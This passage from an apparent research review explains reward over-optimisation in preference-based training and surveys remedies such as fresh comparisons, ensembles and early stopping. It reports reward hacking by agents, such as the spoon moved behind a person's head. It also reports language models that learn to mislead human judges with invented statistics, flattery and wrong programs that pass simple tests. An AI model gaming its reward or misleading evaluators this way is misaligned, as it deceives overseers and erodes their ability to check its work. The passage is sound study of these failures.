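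But the early gain isn't guaranteed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model for 476 steps on a proxy reward for correctness. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 points.

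### Whether more comparisons prolong the gain

Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. The team found no simple formula for how the amount of data affected the results.

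Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, the largest achievable gain in true score is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

The first term follows from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. In a simplified model where the quality of each response is independent of the others, the comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best response it has information about. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n responses exceeds the average by at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which grows very slowly with n.

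To test this, they treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, M, they recorded the highest true score reached before over-optimisation set in. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence that the peak grows slowly with M is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

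If the gain is exactly proportional to √ln M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. The divergence at which training should stop grows with ln M, so it roughly doubles. More comparisons do prolong the gain, but each further extension requires many times more of them than the last.

Aouad and colleagues picked the best of up to 8,192 responses by the reward model's score, or gave high-scoring responses more weight, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so the stopping points don't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

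### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the policies it will train. They took an expert policy for each of three simulated robot tasks and varied how often it acted at random, from never to always. This produced 324 trajectories of very different quality. A simulated judge compared every pair, 52,326 in all. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained one set of agents on that model and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

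| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models gave the failing agents higher scores than the successful ones. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked, but on the wrong reward.

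In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a decrease in distance. The two measures agree on almost every recorded trajectory, so the mistake hardly affected accuracy. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the agent could earn more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. Tien and colleagues call it causal confusion when a reward model relies on something that accompanies success without causing it.

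Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but at scratching only from 0% to 1%. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

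These tasks give reward at every step, and the judge compared the total rewards of whole trajectories. In theory, comparisons are least likely to help under these conditions. The simulated judge made no mistakes in the main experiment, so training on a learned reward can work much worse than training on the environment reward even when every judgement is correct.

### Training a fresh agent on a finished reward model

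In some of the Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues tested, new agents trained on a finished reward model did much worse than the original agents. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied why in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a simulated Cheetah robot. They varied how long the first agent trained while the reward model was being fitted, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of simulated comparisons at 2,000 per run. They then froze the reward model and trained new agents from scratch, five for each of ten runs.

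Training the first agent for longer improved its performance but worsened that of new agents trained with the same reward model. This is probably because the first agent soon behaves well most of the time, so nearly all the comparisons concern good behaviour. The reward model then learns little about the poor behaviour of an untrained agent, which it has to score when a new agent starts training. McKinney and colleagues did not find this effect in a small grid world, where agents learned the task either fully or not at all.

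This complicates the idea that comparisons produce a better-shaped reward. The first agent can benefit from a reward model that changes along with it and is always accurate near its current behaviour, although no single version of that model would teach the task from the beginning.

The problem is less severe when learning starts from a reward function that people wrote. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct such functions, then trained new agents on them. The agents were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair.

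### Judges who cannot tell good answers from bad

Gao and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues used judges that knew the true reward by construction. People often don't know it, and a policy can learn to exploit what they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. People then had 3 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or 10 minutes for a program.

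The researchers used three training rewards. The first was a reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The second was fitted to people's ratings of answers and arguments. The third was for programming, where they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because their judges tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

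| Training reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the trained models became better at defending wrong answers, using invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless.

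Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the environment reward, which here was true correctness. Correctness then improved, which it had not done when the models were trained on substitutes for human judgement. The judges also accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on those substitutes. The time limits probably widened the difference, because judges who were wrong 41% of the time before training had little knowledge to pass on.

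Newer work finds similar effects in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. All four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more common, including unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people tend to prefer responses that match their beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrifices truth for agreement. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

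The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that giving a language-model judge more capacity to reason doesn't always make it more robust to over-optimisation.

### Why the errors do not average out

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. The judge prefers the correct answer 73% of the time. If one judgement in ten is random, this falls to 71%, and enough comparisons will still show which answer is better. But if the wrong answer is written so confidently that the judge overrates it by 1.5, the judge prefers it 62% of the time. Collecting more comparisons then gives a more precise estimate of the judge's preference but doesn't correct the mistake.

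Human errors often lean in the same direction because people share the same mental shortcuts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human judgements and found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which such a bias in the judgements passes to the reward model and then to the policy's behaviour.

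Even random errors can become systematic once a reward model has fitted them. A person who misjudges a response might judge it correctly the next time, but a trained reward model gives it the same wrong score every time. Tien and colleagues found that when the comparisons contained random mistakes, the reward model was still highly accurate, but the agents performed much worse.

Training then favours responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues analyse the mildest case, in which the reward model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score partly selects for noise that raises the score. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, each extra point from the reward model brings only half a point of true score. The true score still rises, so this kind of noise can slow learning but not reverse it. For the true score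 to fall, the errors must grow as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy moves to responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped being useful.

### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. The endless Pong rallies appeared when all the comparisons were collected at the start. Gao and colleagues calculate that if each new reward model restarted the curve, dividing a total distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the true score. In the example above, four rounds would raise the score at d = 20 from 0 to about 5.6. They did not test this, and the assumption that each round restarts the curve is optimistic.

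In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on the choices of a simulated judge, itself a reward model trained on human feedback. Their best method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. It also trained a set of reward models side by side, called an ensemble, and used them to pick the two responses that would be most informative to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a standard method that used 200,000 comparisons of responses from the starting policy. They project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

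Even with frequent updates, earlier methods of this kind improved and then collapsed, until Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every training signal. The collapse may have come from general training instability rather than over-optimisation. None of their policies trained on the judge's own scores, so the experiment shows how to use comparisons better but not whether learning from comparisons beats learning from the true reward.

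Collecting new comparisons during training also failed to fix causal confusion. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, had the simulated judge compare them with one another and with the original recordings, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model was still accurate on test pairs, but the agent still performed poorly.

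Ensembles can also make the reward safer by averaging the scores of several reward models. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely visited the outer room, so a single reward model sometimes gave high scores to places there by accident. Some new agents trained on that model sought out those places and earned almost no true reward. When the scores of five models were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the first one, because the models' accidental errors differed and partly cancelled. Averaging can't remove an error that all the models learned from the same judge.

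### Limits on drift and a return to the environment reward

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, to keep the policy close to where it started. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the true score as stopping early and gave no higher score at any given divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues penalised their agents for leaving the range of behaviour in the comparisons, and the agents performed even worse. The penalty relied on another trained network, which the agents could also exploit. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell at such a small divergence that any limit loose enough to allow learning would probably not have prevented the drop.

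Stopping early works only if someone can tell when the true score has peaked. If the task has an environment reward, the experimenter can easily check by testing the agent on that reward at intervals. Without one, the peak is hard to detect because the predicted reward keeps rising after it.

When an environment reward is available, an agent can also switch to it partway through training. In the worked example, the agent could train on the learned reward first and then on the slow but correct one. The best time to switch is before the peak, at d ≈ 4.5, where improvement from the learned reward has slowed to 0.1 per unit of d. If the earlier progress carries over, the agent reaches about 2.9 at d = 20, compared with 2.0 for the correct reward alone and 0 for the learned reward alone. None of these studies tested such a switch. Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness from the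 start, so their results don't show whether training on correctness can undo habits a model has already picked up from a learned reward.

The evidence for combining the two rewards is stronger. Shum and colleagues' coding agent did better when trained with both test results and a learned score than with either alone. Under their formula, a failed patch could never receive a higher reward than a successful one. This protection depends on the quality of the tests, and it doesn't help on tasks where every attempt fails.
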